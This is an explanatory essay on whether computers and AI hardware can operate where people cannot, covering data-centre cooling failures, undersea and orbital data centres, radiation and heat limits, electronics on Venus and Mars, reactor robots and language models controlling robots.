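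Heat caused similar trouble during the English heatwave of June 2026, when chillers failed and digital systems were disrupted at a Portsmouth hospital (Digital Health, *NHS hospitals declare critical incidents as heat causes IT failures*, 2026). The chillers were running again by the next day, but Portsmouth Hospitals University NHS Trust (2026) found that the weather made everything slow to cool down.

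Cold weather can also cause an outage. In November 2025, trading on CME, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, stopped for more than 10 hours, although the data centre near Chicago never lost power. According to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025), staff and contractors had not followed the procedure for draining the cooling towers before a freeze. The cooling system then became overloaded, and the first attempts to fix it made the problem worse.

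The best-documented recent cooling failure happened without unusual weather. At about 1.24 am local time on 16 July 2026, the supply voltage at a data centre in the Netherlands dropped for three milliseconds. According to Google Cloud (2026), the chillers still had power, but their controller went offline and did not signal the water pumps to restart. With no water flowing, the chillers shut down. Construction work had disabled the backup cooling, and the hall reached 44 °C within about two hours. Google counted 14 hours and 55 minutes of service interruptions.

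A fault in a pump controller can therefore push a data centre out of its operating range in an hour or two, because its own servers keep heating it. In the terms used earlier, most of Google's machines survived but could not operate, while some of the hospital disks did not survive. Every recovery depended on people who could reach the equipment.

Substrate independence lets software escape some of this by running elsewhere, but only if somebody has prepared for the move. After drone strikes damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, customers moved their work to other Amazon sites (Haranas, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, 2026). But when cooling units failed in an Amazon hall in Virginia that May, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase halted nearly all trading for hours. InfoQ's *Coinbase Postmortem Reveals How a Localized AWS Failure Triggered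 a Multi-Hour Trading* (2026) attributes much of the delay to Coinbase's own design, which tied the program that matches buyers with sellers to the affected zone.

### Project Natick

One way to avoid problems with heat, moisture and careless people is to seal the servers in a steel tube and sink it. Microsoft tried this in Project Natick. After a 105-day trial in the Pacific in 2015, the company lowered a capsule the size of a shipping container to the seabed off Orkney, in Scotland, in the spring of 2018. It stayed there for two years, at a depth of 117 feet (36 metres). The local grid, which runs on wind and solar power, supplied the electricity, and heat exchangers like those on submarines passed the heat to the sea. Microsoft filled the capsule with dry nitrogen. Nobody could enter it to make repairs, so servers that failed stayed off.

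Microsoft put the failure rate at sea at one-eighth of that on land. TechSpot reports that 6 of 855 servers failed at sea (0.7 per cent) and 8 of 135 failed in the comparison group on land (5.9 per cent). Microsoft's own total for the capsule is 864, which makes no practical difference. At the land rate, about 50 of the submerged servers would have failed, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Its exact size is much less certain because both counts are small. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval puts the land failure rate at between 3 and 24 times the rate at sea.

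The reason the servers lasted longer is still unknown. The team's main hypotheses were that nitrogen is less corrosive than oxygen and that no one was there to bump components while replacing others. TechSpot adds the steady temperature of the sea as a possible cause. The capsule differed from the land site in all of these ways at once, so the results cannot show which ones mattered. Also testing servers in a sealed, nitrogen-filled room on land would have helped narrow down the cause.

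Svedic remarks that oxygen and water, which people need to live, are harmful to machines. Natick and ASHRAE's research on corrosion are consistent with that remark, but Natick is not a clean test of it, because the result may owe as much to the absence of technicians as to the absence of oxygen. Natick is also odd evidence that machines can run in any environment. Salt water would have ruined the servers, and they did well because a hull kept it out and held conditions steadier than an ordinary data hall does. A vacuum would also exclude oxygen and moisture, but it would have no cold water to carry off the heat.

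The absence of people matters more for a machine that has to look after itself. Natick is good evidence that a computer can operate for two years without maintenance if its owner accepts a few failed servers. It provides little evidence about longer periods, because Microsoft planned to replace all the servers in such a capsule about every five years. Sinking and raising the capsule each took a full day and required unusually calm seas and a barge with winches and robots.

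### Undersea data centres in China

Microsoft did not build more of them, and TechSpot reports that it has discontinued the project. Chinese companies, however, added a module with more than 400 servers to an undersea site off Hainan in February 2025, and builders finished a larger project off Shanghai that October. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China completes construction of world's first wind-powered underwater data center* (2025) gives the Shanghai project's cost as 1.6 billion yuan, about $226 million, and its capacity as 24 megawatts.

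China's wind-powered undersea data centre began operating in May 2026, drawing electricity directly from an offshore wind farm, according to China Daily's *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (2026). It lies 10 metres underwater, about 10 kilometres from the coast. Tom's Hardware's *China says 'world's first' offshore wind-powered underwater data center has entered full* puts the number of servers at 2,000. It is less clear how much of its 24-megawatt capacity is in use, because heise online's *China commissions wind-powered underwater data center* describes a first stage of 2.3 megawatts with further sections to follow.

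The designers expected to use 22.8 per cent less electricity than a land site, over 90 per cent less land and no fresh water. The electricity saving is plausible if the comparison is with an older data centre. Ammon News' *World's first wind-powered underwater datacentre starts operating in China* (2026) attributes 25 to 40 per cent of a traditional site's demand to cooling. But Google reports that cooling and all other overheads add only about a tenth to the electricity its servers use, so no cooling system could save 22.8 per cent there. The saving in fresh water is more convincing, because removing 24 megawatts of heat by evaporation would take about 860 cubic metres of water a day.

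The sea can absorb far more heat than that. If seawater warms by 5 °C as it passes the heat exchangers, removing 24 megawatts of heat takes a flow of about 1.2 cubic metres a second. A gigawatt would take about 50, the flow of a fair-sized river, and would leave a plume of warm water around the site. An undersea site therefore saves land and drinking water, but it still uses another part of the shared environment.

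### Electricity, water and land

The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that tracks energy use, estimates that the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. It projects that they will use about 1,000 a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI sites responsible for around three-quarters of the increase. These totals equal average power use of 55 and 114 gigawatts. The resulting heat is far too little to warm the planet noticeably.

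Data centres put pressure on local supplies of power, water and land. The agency names delays in connecting to the grid among the main limits on growth, and planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can now support. Developers in those places are waiting for grid capacity that homes and factories also use. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water, according to records the city released in 2022. Meta's Hyperion project in Louisiana occupies about 2,250 acres, or 9 square kilometres, much of it former farmland. Supplying a gigawatt from solar panels, at the 40 to 50 watts per square metre used earlier, would take another 20 to 25 square kilometres, plus batteries.

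More than half of the world's people live within 120 miles of a coast, and Microsoft was interested in the seabed partly because servers there would be close to them. A superintelligence with no customers could accept slower links and build farther from people.

Svedic suggests putting data centres in deserts, and companies have already tried this. Scientific American, citing an investigation by SourceMaterial and the Guardian, reports that many have chosen Arizona, parts of Spain and the Middle East because dry air is less likely to damage the equipment. Evaporative cooling also works best in dry air, because its wet-bulb temperature is low. But water is already scarce in these places, and the data centres compete for it with farms and households. Dry cooling would end most of that competition but would require a larger power supply.

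## AI computers in orbit

Several companies want to put AI data centres in orbit for the sunlight. A satellite uses no farmland, river water or grid electricity. Orbit is also the most direct test available of Svedic's idea that machines do well in places people cannot use, since an unprotected person there would pass out within seconds. The companies would have to deal with radiation, launch costs, a vacuum that carries no heat away and having no technicians on site.

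### Nearly constant sunlight

Above the atmosphere, each square metre facing the Sun receives 1,361 watts. A satellite in an ordinary low orbit circles the Earth about every hour and a half and spends up to a third of that time in shadow. A satellite in a dawn–dusk orbit instead follows the line between day and night, passing near both poles with the Sun always to one side. The gravity of the Earth's equatorial bulge slowly turns the plane of the orbit. At the right height and tilt, the plane turns once a year, which keeps it lined up with the Sun as the Earth travels round. Engineers call this a sun-synchronous orbit.

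A solar panel in orbit can collect up to eight times as much energy in a year as one at mid-latitude on the ground, according to Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, which set out Project Suncatcher, Google's research programme on AI satellites. If the cells cover 90 per cent of the panel and convert 22 per cent of the light, as the researchers assume for SpaceX's Starlink satellites, a square metre yields about 270 watts. In orbit, the DGX B200 server would need hardly any batteries and about 53 square metres of panel, compared with 300 to 360 square metres in a sunny place on Earth.

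The supply is also large, so Svedic was right about the energy. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think the low dawn–dusk orbits have room for terawatts of computing, many times the power all the world's data centres use now.

### Google's 81 satellites

Large AI models run on many chips that constantly exchange data, so a space data centre has to connect its satellites almost as well as cables connect the racks in a data centre on the ground. Google's engineers estimate that each link needs to carry about 10 terabits a second. Commercial laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits a second, at least a hundred times less.

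Their solution is to fly the satellites very close together. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so at long range the amount of light a receiver collects falls with the square of the distance. At a tenth of the distance, the receiver collects a hundred times as much light and can work with the fast equipment that data centres already use on optical fibre. In a bench test, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues sent 800 gigabits a second each way across a short gap.

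The example in the paper is a cluster of 81 satellites within a radius of 1 kilometre, about 650 kilometres up. The distance between neighbouring satellites varies from roughly 100 to 200 metres. Nobody has flown a formation this tight and this large. Each satellite follows a slightly different orbit, and the cluster stretches and squeezes twice per circuit without using thrusters. The Earth's bulge slowly pulls the formation apart, but the simulations suggest that a small change to the cluster's shape and modest use of thrusters would hold it together.

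Google eventually wants to put dozens of its AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), on each satellite. An 81-satellite cluster would then have a few thousand chips, about as many as several dozen of Nvidia's 72-processor racks. A computer that size would be useful but small by 2026 standards.

### The radiation test

Radiation harms electronics in two ways. Total ionising dose is the damage that accumulates as fast particles leave electric charge trapped in a chip's insulating layers, gradually degrading the transistors. Engineers measure the dose in rads, and 1 rad is a hundredth of a joule absorbed per kilogram of material. Single-event effects happen suddenly, when one particle passes through the chip and leaves a dense trail of charge that flips a stored bit or crashes the machine, often without lasting damage.

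To measure both, Google's team took Trillium, the company's sixth-generation TPU, to a cyclotron at the University of California, Davis, and fired 67 MeV protons at the chip and its host server while they ran memory tests and AI workloads. (An MeV, or million electronvolts, is a unit of particle energy; 67 MeV protons can cross about 18 millimetres of aluminium.) The team expects a dose of 150 rad a year in the planned orbit, behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimetres of aluminium.

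| Dose | Time to receive it in the planned orbit | Result in the proton beam |
|---|---|---|
| 750 rad | 5 years, the planned mission | No irregularities from accumulated dose |
| 2,000 rad | About 13 years | Memory begins to behave irregularly |
| 15,000 rad | 100 years | No permanent failure from accumulated dose on the one chip tested this far |

A person who received 750 rad at once would probably die, so the machine does better than a human here. Trillium did well for a chip not designed for space, but the table doesn't show that it would last a century in orbit. The beam delivered in minutes or hours the dose that space would deliver over years, it contained protons but not the heavier nuclei in cosmic rays, and a chip can wear out in other ways. The dose also depends on the shield, which weighs 27 kilograms per square metre at that thickness.

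In the single-event tests, a chip running a typical AI workload produced a wrong result without warning about once every 17 rad, which in orbit would be about nine times a year. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that a chip answering one question a second would make roughly one error in 3 million answers, which they consider likely to be acceptable.

Training a model is harder, because many chips work on one calculation and a wrong number from any of them can spread to the rest. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would make a silent error about every six minutes. About every 15 minutes, they would also have a memory error that their built-in correction could detect but not repair. Engineers on Earth already deal with silent errors from other causes by checking results and restarting from saved copies. More checking would probably handle the errors in orbit too, though it would take some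 computing time. Google's team says the effect on training needs further study.

Chipmakers sell processors hardened against radiation, but these are far slower than ordinary commercial chips. Google is betting that a commercial chip with a shield and error checks will do more useful work per kilogram.

### What has run so far

Satellites have run AI programs for some time, mostly for small tasks. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) lists spotting clouds in images, analysing a spacecraft's own sensor data, managing radio links and planning operations. Data-centre chips reached orbit later. In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used to train and run large models, and demonstrated a Google AI model on it, according to NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026).

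The same month, Travis Beals, who leads Suncatcher, announced that Google would launch two prototypes by early 2027 (Beals (2025), in *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*). SpaceX launched the first prototype on 1 October 2026 (Beals (2026), in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*). Google built it with Planet, a satellite-imaging company. Two more are due in 2027 to test the connection between satellites. In November, Google booked a heavy-lift rocket from Blue Origin for Suncatcher satellites (Jewett (2026), in *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*).

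The prototype is the size of a refrigerator and carries four TPUs. Before launch, engineers shook it along all three axes and put it in a vacuum chamber that reproduces the temperatures of space. A machine that doesn't need air still has to survive about ten minutes of launch to reach orbit. *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026) gives launch loads of up to 10 times the force of gravity for the spacecraft and 50 to 100 times for individual parts.

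In orbit, the four chips are to run a small version of Google's Gemma model and answer simple queries for 15 minutes at a time, with breaks to let the satellite cool down. The satellite has about a kilowatt of solar power, and a kilowatt for 15 minutes is 900 kilojoules, enough to warm 20 kilograms of aluminium by 50 °C if none of the heat escaped. Beals told NPR that the radiators are among the heaviest parts on board, and called the flight "a very minimal test". The flight is meant to last a year, and at the end of October Rojas said the work with the chips was still ahead.

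Starcloud's demonstration shows that a modern AI chip can operate in orbit, but the scale is tiny. The two satellites carried five data-centre chips in total, while a single GB200 NVL72 rack on the ground holds 72 and runs day and night.

### Starmind

In January 2026 SpaceX applied to the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses satellites in America, for permission to operate up to a million orbital data centres. SpaceX described them as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization" (quoted in FCC 2026). A Kardashev II civilisation uses the full power of its star. If each satellite had panels for 150 kilowatts, a million of them would intercept only about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. They would still supply 150 gigawatts for computing, nearly three times the average power use of all the world's data centres in 2025.

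The constellation got its name, Starmind, in June (Wall (2026), in *Another 'Star' is born*). The FCC partially approved it on 25 November. The commission put off its decision on some of the application (EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026)). SpaceX must have one satellite in orbit by November 2033, half the constellation by November 2038 and all of it by November 2040 (Neenan (2026), in *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*). SpaceX expects to start much sooner and has told investors that it could deploy its first AI satellites as early as 2028.

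Nvidia followed on 1 December with Kyber Galaxy, a computing platform for orbit that it designed with SpaceX. *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) reports that the platform will go into Starmind satellites and possibly other companies' spacecraft. The plan is more credible now that a leading chipmaker is designing for orbit, but a licence and a product announcement are still far from a working constellation.

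SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) gives an example layout for Starmind that puts about half of the satellites in near-polar orbits, where they can stay in sunlight. The other half would orbit at about 30 degrees to the equator and pass through the Earth's shadow on every circuit. They would need batteries, or would have to stop computing for up to a third of the time.

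### How hot the radiator has to be

AI1, SpaceX's design for an AI satellite, reportedly has a computing payload of 150 kilowatts and a liquid-cooled radiator of 110 square metres. The radiation formula gives the temperature the radiator would need, but the result depends on what the 110 square metres refers to. If it is the size of the panel, the panel can radiate from both faces, a total of 220 square metres. With an emissivity of 0.9,

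T⁴ = 150,000 ÷ (0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 220) ≈ 1.34 × 10¹⁰

so T is about 340 K, or 67 °C. If 110 square metres is the entire radiating surface, T comes to about 404 K, or 131 °C.

Those figures assume that the radiator absorbs nothing. A white coating can radiate infrared well while absorbing only roughly 270 watts of sunlight per square metre, about a fifth of what falls on it. With one face turned directly towards the Sun, a 110-square-metre panel would absorb an extra 30 kilowatts.

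| Radiating surface | Edge-on to the Sun | One radiating face towards the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Both faces, 220 m² | 67 °C | 83 °C |
| One face, 110 m² | 131 °C | 150 °C |

In a dawn–dusk orbit, the radiator is easy to keep edge-on to the Sun, because the Sun stays on one side of the orbit. The Earth's infrared glow is harder to avoid, and would add roughly 10 to 20 kilowatts of heat, making the two-sided radiator 5 to 11 °C hotter.

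Most processors slow down or switch off at around 100 °C, and the coolant has to be cooler than the chip, so the two-sided reading is much more likely. Even 67 °C is warm for coolant, since Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks on the ground are cooled with water at up to 45 °C. SpaceX could use chips that tolerate hotter coolant, add a heat pump, or build a bigger radiator. At 45 °C, a two-sided panel would need about 144 square metres, a third more than AI1's.

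Data centres in space can be cooled without air, by radiating their heat from panels. Cooling 150 kilowatts takes a panel about half the size of a tennis court, much smaller than the roughly 560 square metres of solar panels that would power the satellite. The difficulties are weight and moving heat from a biscuit-sized chip to the far end of the panel.

Some engineers want to get rid of the separate radiator. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) describes a satellite that combines solar cells, chips and radiator in one long panel. A flat panel that absorbs 90 per cent of the sunlight on its front, uses the electricity in chips on its back and radiates from both faces settles at about 58 °C, whatever its size, which is cool enough for the chips to work. The chips must be scattered across the panel so that the heat spreads evenly. Google's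 team also expects mature designs to move in this direction.

Liquid cooling has a long record in orbit. The International Space Station pumps ammonia through large radiators that can reject about 70 kilowatts, roughly half of what AI1 needs. Pumps failed in 2010 and 2013, and astronauts replaced them on spacewalks.

### Launches and price

Everything in orbit has to be launched by rocket, so weight matters. A recent Starlink satellite weighs 575 kilograms and generates about 28 kilowatts by Google's estimate, which is roughly 20 kilograms per kilowatt. At that ratio, a 150-kilowatt satellite would weigh about 3 tonnes. That figure is probably too low, because a Starlink satellite doesn't carry racks of AI chips or the large radiator a 150-kilowatt satellite would need.

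A million such satellites would weigh about 3 million tonnes. Starship, the giant reusable rocket SpaceX is developing, would need over 15,000 flights to lift them at the 200 tonnes a flight that Google's team assumes. If each satellite lasted five years, maintaining the fleet would take about 3,000 flights a year, or eight a day.

According to Canales (2026) in *Starmind*, regulators have approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year, and the rocket has reached orbit twice. He expects a pilot fleet at most. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed the licence, so his forecast deserves some caution. Still, by the rough calculation above, which uses Google's figures, the requirement is about 20 times the number of launches he counts.

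SpaceX replies that Starship will be able to lift "millions of tons" a year once it flies routinely, and that the company already operates over 10,000 satellites, more than anyone else. That record is a fair reason not to dismiss the plan, but the tonnage is the applicant's own forecast for a rocket that has barely begun operating.

Google's argument about cost is more modest and easier to check. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that SpaceX's price per kilogram fell by about 20 per cent each time the total mass it had launched doubled. They start from the arrival of the Falcon Heavy rocket, when the price was about $1,800 a kilogram and SpaceX had launched about 400 tonnes. At that rate, reaching $200 a kilogram would take almost ten more doublings, so SpaceX would have to launch some 370,000 tonnes more. That is about 1,800 Starship flights, or 180 a year until 2035.

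At $200 a kilogram, launching a Starlink-type satellite would cost about $810 per kilowatt for each year of its life. At $3,600 a kilogram, which Google uses as the current price, it would cost $14,700. American data centres pay between $570 and $3,000 a year for a kilowatt of electricity.

| | Cost per kilowatt per year |
|---|---|
| Launch at $3,600 a kilogram | $14,700 |
| Launch at $200 a kilogram | $810 |
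| Electricity for a US data centre | $570–3,000 |

The comparison covers only launch and power costs, leaving out the satellites and chips, and Google's team says it isn't a full economic analysis. The trend also looks different depending on the starting point, and it would have to continue through a change to an entirely new rocket. Beals told NPR that he does not expect computing in orbit to be cheaper within the next five years.

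### Chips that nobody can replace

Technicians can replace failed TPUs in a data centre, but in orbit the simplest remedy is to launch spares. If 5 per cent of the working chips failed each year (an invented rate), 77 per cent would still work after five years, so an operator who wanted full capacity at the end would have to launch about 30 per cent more chips than it needed. Project Natick gives some reason for hope, since fewer than 1 per cent of its sealed servers failed in two years, but those servers were surrounded by cold seawater and exposed only to ordinary levels of radiation.

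Brandon Lucia, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told NPR that upkeep in space could cost 10 or even 100 times as much as on the ground. Chips also go out of date, so operators on Earth replace them every few years and keep the building, power line and cooling plant. A satellite operator who wants newer chips also has to launch a new solar array and radiator, unless robots can swap the parts in orbit.

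### The shared sky

Moving computers to orbit would relieve pressure on land and fresh water but put pressure on other shared resources. The Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, and the American Astronomical Society have raised concerns about collisions, the effect of burning satellites on the atmosphere, and interference with telescopes, according to *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026). If a million satellites each lasted five years, about 550 would burn up every day.

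SpaceX calculates that its satellites would occupy only 0.005 per cent of the space between 500 and 2,000 kilometres up, counting a tube 1 kilometre wide around each orbit. That leaves plenty of room as long as every satellite stays under control, but a dead satellite or a cloud of debris doesn't stay in its tube. The company also promises to make the satellites too faint to see with the naked eye and to deploy them in phases. It promises to study their effects on the atmosphere with federal agencies as it deploys them, so it is asking for permission before it has that data.

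### If the launches stopped

Simple electronics can survive in orbit for decades. AMSAT-OSCAR 7, an amateur radio satellite launched in 1974, stopped transmitting in 1981 when its batteries failed. In 2002 it began transmitting again, powered directly by its solar panels whenever they were in sunlight. A dormant AI might restart in a similar way, provided its memory stayed intact.

Operating in orbit is more demanding, and Starcloud and Google have only begun to do it. The radiation tests and heat calculations don't rule out large AI computers in orbit, and with enough launches they could become common. In this sense, Svedic's claim holds up reasonably well. Moravec's description of the sunlit vacuum as benign for electronics is too optimistic, because the chips need a shield, error checks and a radiator that can outweigh most other parts of the satellite.

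No orbital computer comes close to sustaining itself. Orbital computers generate their own electricity, but their chips, solar cells, pumps and thruster fuel all come from Earth. Sunlight is the only resource available in their orbits, and engineers have so far made little more than samples and a few small parts in space. If launches stopped, a Starmind-like fleet whose satellites last five years would lose about a fifth of its machines each year. Careful use might extend those five years to a decade or so. A superintelligence running on such a fleet would depend on chip factories, rocket plants and launch sites on the ground, and would have a strong interest in what happened to them.

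## Electronics and robots on Venus, on Mars and in damaged reactors

In Svedic's comparison, computers can operate across a much wider range of temperatures than people can. Conditions on Venus, on Mars and inside wrecked nuclear reactors have tested how well machines tolerate temperature, pressure, radiation and dust. A few of these machines ran for many years, and others stopped within hours.

### Two hours on Venus

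The surface of Venus is about 460 °C, hot enough to melt lead, and the pressure of its carbon dioxide atmosphere there is 92 times Earth's air pressure. In 1970 the Soviet probe Venera 7 became the first to transmit from the surface, for 23 minutes. Venera 13 set the record of 127 minutes in March 1982, although its designers had planned for only 32.

The later Venera landers carried ordinary electronics inside an insulated pressure vessel. The carrier spacecraft chilled the lander before it entered the atmosphere, and a lithium salt in the vessel absorbed heat by melting, as ice does in a cooler. Once the salt had melted, the electronics warmed up until they failed.

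Conditions on Venus are much milder high in the atmosphere. In 1985 two Soviet balloons drifted about 54 kilometres above the surface, where the temperature is around 30 °C and the pressure is about half that at sea level on Earth. They transmitted for almost two days on batteries.

### Why hot silicon stops switching

A transistor is a switch, and it has to be able to turn off. Pure silicon conducts poorly at room temperature because its atoms hold on to nearly all their electrons. Chipmakers add traces of other elements, which supply a known number of mobile charges, and the transistor turns off when a voltage keeps those charges out of a narrow channel. Heat shakes extra electrons loose throughout the crystal. Their number n follows

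n ∝ T^(3/2) × e^(−E/2kT)

T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and E is the band gap, the energy needed to free one electron. Silicon's band gap is about 1.1 electronvolts. The number of loose electrons grows roughly a millionfold between a warm room and the surface of Venus. In much of the chip, they then outnumber the charges the chipmaker put there, and current flows whether the transistor is on or off. Most commercial chips fail at much lower temperatures, somewhere above 125 to 150 °C.

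Silicon carbide, a compound of silicon and carbon, has a band gap about three times as large as silicon's. By the same formula, it has fewer loose electrons at 460 °C than silicon has at room temperature.

### The silicon carbide circuits

NASA's Glenn Research Center has built working circuits from this material. NASA reports that two of them ran for 521 hours in a chamber that reproduces Venus's heat, pressure and gases, with no cooling or protective packaging. A later test lasted 60 days, according to NASA's *Integrated Circuits to Enable Exploration of the Harshest Environments*. That is nearly 700 times as long as Venera 13 lasted on the surface.

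Glenn's circuits have run for longer still in ovens. *Yearlong 500 C Operational Demonstration of Up-Scaled 4H-SiC JFET Integrated Circuits* describes the first chips to work stably for over a year at 500 °C in air. But *Prolonged 500 C Operation of 100+ Transistor Silicon Carbide Integrated Circuits* found that some chip materials that hold up in hot air behave differently in Venus's gases, so an oven is an easier test than Venus. Wiring is another weak point. One later generation of chips did worse than its predecessor because its metal connections cracked, and the engineers had to rework the manufacturing process.

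The chips that lasted a year were very small circuits, with 175 or more transistors each, up from 24 in the previous durable design. Each processor in Nvidia's DGX B200 server has 208 billion transistors, about 1.2 billion times as many as a 175-transistor chip. A chip that small can amplify a sensor's signal or do simple logic, which would be very useful on a weather station, but it cannot run a language model or even do the work of a 1970s pocket calculator.

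The circuits could still make Venus missions much lighter, because landers would not need a cooled vessel for their electronics. NASA engineers compare a 20-kilogram lander of this kind, which lasts 60 days, with one of more than 500 kilograms that lasts a day.

### Hardened processors on Mars

Mars is much less harsh on silicon electronics than Venus, but its thin air and lack of a global magnetic field let in cosmic rays. The Perseverance rover, which landed in 2021, has two main computers with radiation-hardened processors. Their designers chose insulating layers that trap less charge and added barriers that stop a stray particle from starting a short circuit. They also added extra transistors to the cells that store bits, so that a particle striking one part of a cell does not flip the bit. Other hardened systems do each calculation three times and use the majority result.

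All this makes a chip larger and slower, and testing it for space takes years. Perseverance's processor is derived from a 1997 desktop chip and runs about 400 million instructions a second. A B200 processor does about 4.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, around 10 million times as many. The comparison is rough because an instruction and an 8-bit operation are different units of work. The B200 also draws about a hundred times as much power as the rover's computer board, so it does roughly 100,000 times as many operations per watt.

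The Curiosity rover's type of radiation-hardened processor can withstand at least 200,000 rad, whereas the memory of Google's AI chip began to malfunction at 2,000. But Curiosity measured only about 8 rad a year on the surface of Mars, so even Google's chip would take 250 years to accumulate 2,000. Sudden errors are a greater danger than the accumulated dose, because a computer crash during landing could destroy a rover that cost over $2 billion.

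NASA took more risk with Ingenuity, a small helicopter that travelled with Perseverance. It was a technology demonstration, so NASA could try faster commercial chips. Space Daily reports that Ingenuity flew 72 times instead of the planned five, until a rough landing damaged its rotor in January 2024.

The rover still carries the helicopter's radio base station, which has a processor that was common in smartphones in the mid-2010s. The processor is more than 100 times as fast as the rover's main computers, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars*, from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the rover for NASA. JPL's engineers now use the processor to run a program that locates the rover by comparing its panoramic photographs with maps made from orbit. In a trial on data from 264 earlier stops, the program found the right place every time.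 The chip's memory has some faults, but Biesiadecki and Romano (2026) describe a workaround that lets the program run.

### Cold nights, dust and power

Temperatures on Mars can fall to −90 °C at night. The cold does less harm to the silicon than to the parts around it. Batteries deliver less energy, and solder joints crack as they shrink and expand every day. Rovers therefore keep their electronics in an insulated, heated box.

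NASA's rover Opportunity used solar panels for power, and electric heaters and a few small pellets of plutonium for warmth. It landed on Mars in 2004 for a mission planned to last 90 Martian days, and it worked for more than 14 years. Then a dust storm covered the planet. At the beginning of June 2018 the panels were collecting about 645 watt-hours a day. By 10 June they were collecting 22, enough to charge a phone once or twice, and the rover sent its last signal that day. Engineers tried for months to contact it, and NASA ended the mission in February 2019. Nobody knows which part failed first, but the loss of power almost certainly led to the failure.

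Perseverance has a generator that turns the heat of decaying plutonium into electricity, so it does not depend on sunlight. The generator produced about 110 watts at launch, and its leftover heat warms the rover. A DGX B200 would need 130 of these generators. It would also be harder to cool than one might expect in such a cold place, because Martian air is so thin. If the air warmed by the same 15 °C as on Earth, the fans would have to move roughly 80 cubic metres a second, a hundred times the volume needed at sea level on Earth. A large radiator would be more practical.

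Farther out, the two Voyager probes have been running since 1977 on the same kind of generator. Each has under 70 kilobytes of memory, less than a photograph on a phone takes up. Their power supply shrinks by about 4 watts a year, and engineers keep them going by switching off instruments and heaters. They are the best evidence that a computer can operate for decades without repair.

### Robots in damaged reactors

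At Chernobyl in 1986, a West German robot broke down on a roof littered with pieces of the reactor core. A Soviet machine based partly on Moon-rover designs did better, but about 3,800 men in lead aprons did most of the clearing, shovelling for a minute or two each.

Three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan melted down in March 2011. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric, estimates that they hold 880 tonnes of fuel debris, a mixture of melted fuel, metal and concrete. In 2018 a probe inside Unit 2 measured about 40 sieverts an hour in one spot, which would give a person a fatal dose in around ten minutes. At that rate, about 4,000 rad an hour for electronics, Google's AI chip would reach its 2,000 rad in half an hour, although gamma rays and protons do not do exactly the same damage.

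Rubble and cables have caused as much trouble as radiation. In October 2011 a Japanese rescue robot called Quince lost its communication cable in Unit 2, and operators had to abandon it. A snake-like robot got stuck in Unit 1 in April 2015 after about 10 metres. In February 2017 operators pulled a cleaning robot out of Unit 2 after about two hours because radiation was darkening its camera image. A week later, debris jammed one of its successor's tracks. That July, a swimming robot the size of a loaf of bread filmed what appeared to be melted fuel in Unit 3.

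Tokyo Electric had intended to start removing debris in 2021 but first tried in August 2024, using a telescopic rod about 22 metres long with a small gripper at the end. That attempt stopped because workers had lined up the rod's push-pipes in the wrong order. In September the cameras at the tip failed, probably because radiation had charged their electronics. The crew brought out 0.7 grams in November, and a second retrieval in April 2025 added about 0.2 grams. The two samples together make up a billionth of the debris. In July 2025 the company put off full-scale removal until 2037 or later, and its plans for 2026 called for a heavy robotic arm to take more samples from Unit 2.

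The rod suits a damaged reactor because it contains very little computing hardware. Only a camera and a gripper go near the fuel, while the operators and their screens are in a shielded room elsewhere. Better software would not have kept the cameras working, though it might well have helped a robot find a way around the rubble.

### General AI models in control of robots

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested how well language models could control a simulated humanoid in unfamiliar surroundings. The robot had 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model practised five times and kept only its notes and code. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

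The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part on a conveyor. The models adapted well to a new room, and all of them reached the goal in every attempt at the navigation task. They adapted badly to soft or awkward objects. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model got all the laundry into the washing machine.

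Results on real robots are lower but rising fast. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) describes a test by the robotics company XDOF in which a two-armed robot attempted 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2 per cent, compared with 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It was the first model to unfold a T-shirt, after 143 failed attempts by others. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the top language model finishes only one in ten of the hardest tasks on another real-robot benchmark, at about 30 minutes and $115 per success. Playground calculates that it would finish nine in ten within a year if the pace since September continued. That is a large extrapolation from three months of data, but today's low score is weak evidence about next year's.

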